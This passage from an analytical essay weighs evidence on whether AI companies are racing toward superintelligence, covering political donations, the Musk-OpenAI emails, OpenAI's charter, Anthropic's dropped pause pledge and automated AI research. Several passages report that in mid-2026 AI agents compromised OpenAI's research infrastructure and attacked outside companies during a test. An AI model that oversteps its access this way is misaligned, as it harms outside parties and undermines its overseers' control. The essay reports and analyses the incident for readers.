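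Democrats won all nine of those races, so the results may owe more to a good year for Democrats than to anyone's opinion of AI, though voters may also have resented the money. High success rates from such committees are no better as evidence of public support, because committees can improve their record by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway. According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the crypto industry's main committee won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

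### Belief or business?

A donation to Leading the Future is good evidence that the donor wants lighter regulation, especially from the states, but much weaker evidence that the donor wants to build superintelligence as fast as possible. A company that has to follow many different state laws would save money if Congress replaced them with a single law, even a strict one. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes blocking state rules as a central aim of the spending, and the bill that made Bores a target was a state bill.

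Andreessen and Horowitz have both beliefs and investments at stake. Their firm owns part of OpenAI, and the firm and its founders have given a total of $74 million to crypto and AI committees, according to Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Giving to both causes seems to reflect a general dislike of regulation in industries where they invest more than a belief specific to AI. Broockman and colleagues found that technology founders were already hostile to regulation in 2017, which suggests that the dislike may be sincere. The donations alone, without the 2023 manifesto, would not show that Andreessen was an accelerationist.

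The size of a gift isn't a reliable measure of conviction either. Someone with $2 billion who gives away $25 million loses 1.25% of their fortune, the same share as someone with $200,000 in savings who gives $2,500. The larger gift could also easily pay for itself if it stopped a law that would have reduced the value of the donor's shares.

A change in political spending may reveal little about an executive's views. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, but he told OpenAI's staff that he no longer intended to because the subject had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits pressure from employees. Brockman may hold exactly the same opinions about regulation as before. A few days later, Altman said that AI money in politics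 clearly wasn't working, but he was judging a tactic (Charles, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*).

The same caution applies to Anthropic's $20 million. Its leaders may believe that stronger rules would prevent a catastrophe, but those rules might also burden less careful competitors more than Anthropic. 锦缎 makes a similar point about Amodei's call for pacing, which came shortly before a planned share sale and while the company's revenue growth was slowing. It suggests that the danger may be real and that the leading companies may also want to make their lead permanent.

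### A few loud voices

A small group that posts often can easily make its views seem common online. Suppose 20 of 1,000 investors are accelerationists who each post about AI 50 times a month, while the other 980 each post once. Accelerationists would make up 2% of the investors but write just over half of the posts. Journalists looking for an investor's opinion would also find the accelerationists first, and their articles would make the view seem even more common.

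Loose use of the label "accelerationist" also makes the view seem more common than it is. Applying it to everyone who opposes a coordinated slowdown groups Huang, LeCun, Zuckerberg and Burry together, even though Burry thinks there is nothing to slow down and Zuckerberg wants each company to choose a safe pace for itself. Support for pacing can also look broader than it is. The heads of the biggest labs endorsed it within hours of each other, which made opinion across the technology industry seem to have shifted, although nobody had surveyed the rest of the industry.

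A small group can have a great deal of influence. Campaign Legal Center calculates in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that a handful of AI companies, executives and investors, on both sides of the argument over regulation, gave more than $180 million ahead of the midterms. White argues that much of the crypto committees' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. The same could be true of AI. One investor who can pay for a $10 million campaign against a lawmaker may deter her from sponsoring an AI bill, even if few other investors oppose it. November's defeats probably made that threat less frightening, but Leading the Future still had just over $20 million.

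Executives can also affect the pace of AI without spending anything on politics. Zuckerberg runs Meta, which builds frontier models, and Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to many of the other companies that do. If every other frontier company agreed to slow down and Meta refused, they would have to decide whether to let it catch up.

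## What have the companies said about their aims and motives?

Several frontier companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. In his January blog post *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In his June essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) described OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company".

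### OpenAI's goal and its conditions

When OpenAI published a policy paper on superintelligence in April 2026, Goldman (2026) explained that the company uses the term for AI that can outperform the smartest humans. Altman doesn't expect superintelligence to follow immediately from AGI. TIME reported that in December 2024 he predicted "a long continuation" between the two. A year later, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he wrote that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade. These statements are strong evidence that OpenAI aims to build superintelligence, but only weak evidence that it is rushing to do so.

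OpenAI has also published warnings. In November 2025 it wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them, and that the whole field might need to slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. But the condition about alignment and control applies to deployment, and a model can do harm before then, as happened in the summer of 2026 when agents attacked outside companies during a test.

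OpenAI has written that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it is safe. The automated researchers it wants to build would work under human supervision. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman had already called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". A defender of OpenAI would say that human supervision separates this work from the fully autonomous version. A critic would answer that a company in a hurry will supervise its agents less as they get better. Fortune reported that in September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged gaps in what it knew how to do safely.

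Altman remained enthusiastic about superintelligence after the summer's security incident. He said that July that it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Fortune, 2026). Seven weeks later he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). These positions are compatible, because a company can aim for superintelligence and still support developing it more slowly.

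### The same goal under other names

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues write in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that the number of efforts explicitly aiming at superintelligence has "increased markedly". They name Meta and Alibaba among the established companies that have joined. Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, so they have a reason to emphasise the trend, but the companies' own announcements support their claim.

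| Company | Its leaders' name for the goal | What they mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superintelligence | AI that outperforms the smartest humans |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | AI beyond human ability that each person directs towards their own goals |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | The company's only planned product |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Extremely capable AI that stays under human control and serves people |
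| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence | AI that improves itself and surpasses humans |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" |
| SpaceXAI | Understanding the universe | A purpose for AI, with no stated level of ability |

Meta gathered its AI researchers into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025. In a public letter that July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta had begun to see glimpses of AI systems improving themselves. He contrasted his plan with those of unnamed rivals, who he said wanted to control superintelligence centrally and use it to automate all valuable work. The letter was partly about who should hold the power that superintelligence brings, a concern OpenAI's founders raised ten years earlier.

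Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, promising to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. An accelerationist could endorse the aim of moving fast, but keeping safety ahead could require the company to stop advancing capabilities altogether if safety research stalled.

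Microsoft is unusual in naming superintelligence as an aim while rejecting the idea of a race. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman announced a superintelligence team and wrote that Microsoft rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". He described systems built for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, and said that people must remain in control. If Microsoft keeps to that, it is building something narrower and probably safer than its rivals are. But Suleyman announced the team about a week after Microsoft renegotiated its contract with OpenAI and won the right to pursue AGI independently. To a sceptic, Microsoft seems to have joined the race as soon as it could, without calling it a race.

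Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, said at a conference in September 2025 that AGI was a starting point and that the company's ultimate aim was superintelligence, to be reached through AI that improves itself. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and he was speaking to its customers.

Google DeepMind's leaders talk mostly about AGI. For years Demis Hassabis summed up the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In a 2023 scale of AI abilities, the company's researchers defined superintelligence, the top level, as a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. The level below it is AI that outperforms 99% of skilled adults. Hassabis's second step would seem to require something near the top of that scale.

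Anthropic's Dario Amodei also avoids the word "superintelligence". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects "Powerful AI" if current trends continue for another year or two. In 2024 he described this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work many times faster than a person. In the newer essay he also considers a world with AI that is "better than everyone at everything". Such AI would meet most definitions of superintelligence, so readers can infer little from Anthropic's choice of words about how far it intends to go.

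Musk launched xAI, now SpaceXAI, in July 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe". He said at the time that he would pause superintelligence development if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic.

Mission statements like these also help companies recruit. While editing the announcement of OpenAI's founding in December 2015, Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Researchers who could work anywhere may prefer a company that promises to change history, so every company has a reason to describe its goal as grandly as possible. The statements may therefore exaggerate how directly the companies are pursuing superintelligence, though hiring hundreds of people to build it makes a company's pursuit of it more real.

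### "Someone other than Google"

Altman and Musk's private messages about OpenAI became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in chronological order, starting on 25 May 2015. At the time, Altman ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and Google had owned DeepMind for about a year.

Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

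Before he proposed building AI, Altman asked whether it could be stopped. He said the project would comply with regulation and "aggressively support" it, and a month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Someone who believed that AI was inevitable and that one company was about to control it could have written all of this in good faith.

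The same emails also support a less flattering account. Altman dismissed the possibility of stopping AI in a single sentence and didn't explain what was wrong with Google. The project he described in June was meant to create "the first general AI", and being first is not necessary for making AI safe. He also advised delaying a planned letter about regulation until the new organisation had started. He may have thought the letter would have more influence then, but the delay meant that work on building AI started before the campaign for regulation.

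Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind began before OpenAI had announced itself. On launch day, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. In February 2016, Musk wrote that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

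Musk's stated reason was that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is mainly a fear about power. Amadori and colleagues distinguish between people who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate everyone else and people who expect that nobody will be able to control it. Those who fear domination have an obvious reason to enter the race, because they expect the winner to rule. Those who fear losing control gain less from a different winner, unless that winner is better at keeping AI under control.

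OpenAI's founders also knew about the danger of losing control of AI. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly, as OpenAI had promised, might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, in case someone unscrupulous used its work to build an unsafe system. He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to his message.

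### Money and control

OpenAI's founders soon found that being first would be expensive. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and have the best AI results every year. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough to build AGI. The founders began to plan a for-profit company, which could raise more money than a charity, and then quarreled over who would control it.

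On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman, expressing doubts about both. They told Musk that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" by people such as Hassabis, but that the structure under discussion would let Musk become a dictator. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk ended the negotiations nine minutes later.

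This letter is some of the best evidence about motives in the collection, because its writers criticised themselves and risked losing their most important backer. It supports the view that the founders sincerely feared a concentration of power. It also shows that people who had worked closely together for almost two years, and knew far more than any outsider does, could not tell how much ambition and money motivated their colleagues.

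In January 2018 Musk forwarded figures on Google's research output and said OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He later argued that only Tesla, his car company, could pay for a serious competitor. Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to expand but wrote that it was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", adding, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In the same email he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and said the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit meant to help companies cooperate, had been Hassabis's way to "steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman may have been sincere about safety and also seen that emphasizing it helped with fundraising and hiring.

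Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he said OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The founders had set out to offer an alternative to a rich company, but within four years they had concluded that they needed a comparable budget. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, explaining that its need for computing power had forced it to grow much faster than planned.

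### What the lawsuit settled

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

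The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* stressed that the jury rejected Musk's claims "on the procedural ground that he waited too long", so the outcome does not show whether OpenAI's founders betrayed their mission. Musk's motives were also disputed. By 2026 he ran a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was suing to slow down a rival. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that the trial had exposed the "outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires steering the technology.

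The emails need some caution because the parties to a lawsuit chose many of them. OpenAI (2024) released its batch under the headline "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", with a timeline that presents Musk as leaving when he couldn't have full control. Musk's lawyers picked emails that made Altman look deceptive. Some passages are redacted, and the founders had some of their most important conversations elsewhere. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he would rather not put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in an email. But the messages from 2015 predate the dispute by years, and neither man could have expected a court to publish them, so they are probably more candid than anything the companies have written for the public since.

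### A promise to stop competing

In a charter published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

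OpenAI's charter commits it to helping a safety-conscious competitor that shares its values and is close to building AGI first. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it said it was willing to merge with such an organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors received nothing. Taken at face value, the charter puts the safe development of AGI ahead of OpenAI's own chance to build it.

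The promise was also easy to keep, because it would take effect only if OpenAI was behind. While in the lead, OpenAI could go as fast as it liked. It would also decide for itself which rivals were safety-conscious, whether they shared its values and how close they were. Despite promising to give way to a safer rival, OpenAI planned to be in front, writing elsewhere in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough.

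In 2026 the condition in OpenAI's charter for helping a rival seemed close to being met. Amodei expected Powerful AI within a year or two if progress continued, and no large developer talked more about safety than Anthropic. If OpenAI believed him and considered Anthropic value-aligned, it had a reason to stop competing and offer its help. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic would not get there first, since OpenAI's own leaders were talking about AGI arriving by September. The charter has no instructions for what to do if two companies reach the threshold together, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

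Altman published a new set of principles, *Our principles*, on 26 April 2026. Euronews (2026) compared it with OpenAI's charter and found "no mention of stepping aside to help a greater cause". Instead, Altman (2026) wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI left the charter on its website, though, and didn't announce that it was withdrawing the promise to step aside.

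A joint halt could be an improvement because it could include everyone, whereas joining one of the several companies near the frontier would leave the others racing. But Altman wrote only that he expected such cooperation. He did not commit to it, and he gave no trigger comparable to the charter's two years. In the same document he warned against "a small handful of companies" controlling superintelligence. OpenAI's founders had feared that Google would gain such control, and by 2026 OpenAI was plainly a candidate for it too.

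In a September essay on OpenAI's website, Jakub Pachocki wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This promise goes further than the charter in one respect, because it could slow OpenAI down even while it was ahead, though OpenAI would still decide when that was needed.

### Anthropic and the frontier

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They believed that powerful AI was coming whether or not they built it, and that it would be better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They also argued that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models.

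In March 2023 Anthropic explained how it would try to avoid making the race worse. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That decision probably put Anthropic at a large disadvantage, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and became a household name.

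The argument started a year later, in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 and said that its largest version, Opus, beat its competitors on most common tests. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had told him that the company was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen had formed a similar impression when he talked to Amodei in 2022, that Anthropic would train models at the frontier for research but release only the second best.

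Whether Anthropic broke a promise by releasing Claude 3 depends on what it had promised. Its written policy covered publishing research and being thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities, and it had not ruled out releasing the best model in any public document. Opus's lead was also small. Anthropic compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and noted below the results that a newer version of GPT-4 had scored higher. The word "meaningfully" can be read in many ways, and a model that is slightly ahead on some tests may not push anyone to go faster.

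Critics answered that people had invested in Anthropic, or gone to work there, partly because they believed it would hold back. If several well-informed people misunderstood the policy in the same way, Anthropic benefited from the misunderstanding and could have corrected it. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This sounded quite different from the cautious statement of the month before. The pitch doesn't contradict Anthropic's founding argument, since a cautious company that wants to influence a race needs money to stay in it, but investors who heard it were funding a company that intended to lead.

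Anthropic's leaders have acknowledged the danger. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block unsafe releases, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. These rules would apply to Anthropic too. Admirers see him as asking for restraint that his company can't sustain alone, while critics object that he keeps building AI despite putting the odds of disaster at 10% or more.

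### Joining the race to change the winner

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have similar origins.

| Company | What its founders feared | What they started instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google would build AGI first and control it | A nonprofit rival to DeepMind |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Less careful developers would have the frontier to themselves | A company that studies safety on its own frontier models |
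| xAI, 2023 | Other companies were training AI to be dishonest | A company meant to build an AI that seeks the truth |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Commercial pressure would crowd out safety | A company with nothing to sell before superintelligence |

Musk co-founded two of the four companies, and founders of the other two had worked at OpenAI. Each new company added a competitor. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic is one reason companies now build stronger models as if they were in a race.

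The pattern doesn't fit every company. Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba were large businesses long before they took up superintelligence, and DeepMind's founders started in 2010, when they had hardly anyone to race against. One of them, Shane Legg, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, so he was worried about the technology itself before he had a rival.

Even where the pattern fits, fear of a worse winner may not have been the founders' main motive. They also stood to gain money and fame, and they found the work fascinating. A founder who mostly wanted to prevent a bad outcome would be relieved to see a careful rival in the lead and might even join it, as OpenAI promised to do. None of the four companies has yet dropped out because its founders judged a rival careful enough. At most one of the four can be the most careful, but the founders of each may sincerely believe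 that theirs is.

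## Do the companies act as if they are racing?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later it published Pachocki's warning against scaling at maximum speed, along with figures on how much of its research AI agents were doing. Constantin (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that the figures counted against the case for a slowdown.

Ordinary competitors also hurry to launch products, so better evidence of a race toward superintelligence would be behavior that commercial motives don't explain, such as investing in self-improving AI that customers haven't asked for.

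### Launches close together

Rival companies often release strong models within days of each other. The table lists some of the closest launches since the start of 2025, followed by two major releases from mid-2026.

| First launch | Rival's launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | GPT-4.5, 27 February | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August | 2 days |
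| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December | 17 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | Same day |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 86 days |

Many short gaps between rival launches would occur by chance. If four companies each release four notable models a year on random dates, a rival's launch will follow within six days about three times a year. The table has three such gaps in 2025. A same-day launch would happen by chance about once in four years, so the one in February 2026 may have been deliberate. But a company can time a finished model's launch to draw attention away from a rival without having tested the model any less.

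Moving a launch date is stronger evidence of racing. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He told them to make ChatGPT faster and more reliable, and postponed advertising and other projects. The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought GPT-5.2 forward from later in the month, though the company said it had been working on the model for many months. Any company might do the same if a competitor threatened its main product, so ordinary competition explains the episode at least as well as a race to superintelligence.

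### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangers. Testers had six months to check GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

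Automated tests can run thousands of known checks in an afternoon, but they are worse at finding dangers that nobody thought to look for. Thorough testing also costs companies more revenue now that releases are more frequent. If a model stays competitive for only three months, two months of testing takes up most of its best earning period. Commercial pressure could therefore explain the cuts to testing without any ambition to build superintelligence. The companies would still be racing in the sense of giving up care for speed, unless the automated tests were as good as the testing they replaced.

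Later evidence about testing is mixed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral received failing grades, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its grades reflect its own view of what matters. But xAI and OpenAI face many of the same rivals, so the large gap between their results suggests that competition doesn't determine how much care companies take.

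The Future of Life Institute also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed bans on military uses of their AI since 2024. Government contracts are worth a lot of money, so ordinary business motives are enough to explain these reversals.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to stay more careful than the other developer.

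The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose a careless company's model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and added another 0.2 percentage points, it could argue that the increase was small compared with the existing risk. But if ten companies each added that much by the same reasoning, the total risk would double to 4%.

OpenAI may loosen its safety rules if a rival is careless, but Anthropic has a clause that works in the opposite direction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt, and commits the company to staying in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

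These clauses best fit companies that are racing reluctantly, because they make a company's caution depend on how cautious its rivals are. Ordinary commerce explains them less well than it explains release dates. An airline that announced it might inspect its planes less often if a competitor did would lose passengers. Accelerationism doesn't explain them well either, because an accelerationist company would have no reason to promise stricter safeguards when its rivals adopted them.

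### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, committing to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

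Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The company had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but passing them didn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but more powerful models had arrived before the trials ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. And one company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection against the world's best state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible".

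The difficulty of measuring danger is a strange reason to give up a promise to pause, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous needs to be more cautious. Anthropic replies that it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases anyway. The impossibility of some safeguards is an even weaker reason, because a promise to stop until the safeguards are ready matters most when nobody knows how to build them.

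Anthropic's better argument is that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on. The careless developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. But Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would put it at a disadvantage, before a pause had made it fall behind anyone.

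Critics see less principle in the decision. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Anthropic first had its powerful Mythos-class models in the same month it removed the promise, though that could be a coincidence, and it didn't release them to the general public until June.

Anthropic added new obligations when it removed the old one. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review the report. It must also publish safety goals and grade its own progress toward them, though it says they are not hard commitments. Outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's models than before, but no finding in a published report would require the company to stop a training run.

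The change could have been commercial, since any company would like to be free of a promise that could halt work on its main product. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Whatever the motives, the decision is strong evidence that Anthropic bases its pace partly on what its rivals do.

### Handing research over to AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the agents as producing three days of "research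 output" for each human day, but the figure measures only how long they run. A researcher who leaves four agents running all day adds four agent-workdays to the total, even if three produce nothing useful.

OpenAI is spending heavily on AI agents for its researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users.

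Much of this spending has an ordinary commercial motive, because every software company wants its programmers to get more done. The figures are also good advertising, and OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in a pitch about what businesses could do with its products.

Commercial motives explain less well what OpenAI wants the agents to become. The company announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has set no date for solving the safety problems that it admits stand in the way of full recursive self-improvement.

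OpenAI's plan to automate AI research by a particular date is some of the best evidence that it is deliberately moving toward self-improving AI, because a company that only wanted to sell useful software would not need to do that. Pachocki says OpenAI must do it to stay at the frontier, which is further evidence that the company is hurrying because of its rivals. However, people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and very little of the agents' work is high-level planning. OpenAI also hopes the automated researcher will help with alignment, and it promises to slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough.

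Anthropic has defined a threshold at which automated research would call for much stronger safeguards. A model would meet it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider it met if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. METR estimates that Anthropic's models made two years' worth of gains in one year, which suggests that the company may be close to the second condition, though Anthropic's policy compares progress over a longer period. Anthropic wouldn't be obliged to pause after crossing the threshold, but it plans to improve security, keep records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and have an outside expert review its risk report.

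### Delays and a partial pause

Anthropic's Mythos class is the clearest case of a company holding back a finished model. Amodei said Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, Anthropic had sold that ability to the public for only about four months before a rival almost caught up.

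Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait. If criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and lost customers. A company that cared only about profit might have delayed the release, though perhaps not for four months. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that it will slow its research.

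Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, US officials ordered the company to restrict the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Lawfare reports that the model returned on 1 July. Because the government imposed the delay, we can't infer from it whether Anthropic was willing to wait.

OpenAI's partial pause began on 20 July, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused its latest models intended for release from undergoing reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts. According to OpenAI, most of the computing power that still went to Astra-class experiments was used to test the new security measures. Some other research continued.

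OpenAI restricted Astra again on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that the model might have "critical" hacking abilities under the company's framework. Researchers could run it only in more secure environments. Over the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

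These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI had sharply slowed work on one kind of model but kept its chips almost as busy. Whether this slowed progress depends on what researchers learned from the other work. Experiments on a smaller model might improve only that model, or they might reveal a technique that makes Astra's successor stronger.

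Ordinary prudence explains the July pause well, since most companies would stop and repair their systems after their software had attacked another business. The August restrictions are better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI imposed them in response to what Astra might be able to do. But OpenAI released Astra to customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after finding the warning signs. Kahn reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

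A lasting shift of computing power to alignment would be even stronger evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Its September 2026 figures sort the agents' work by task, such as building and running experiments, so they don't show how much of it goes to alignment.

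### How an unreleased model can speed up research

A company can hold a model back from the public and still use it to build the next one. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos-class models during the months when most customers couldn't. They reported large gains from the company's best model in the March 2026 survey, which took place in the middle of that period. Anthropic's research may have been going faster than ever during those months.

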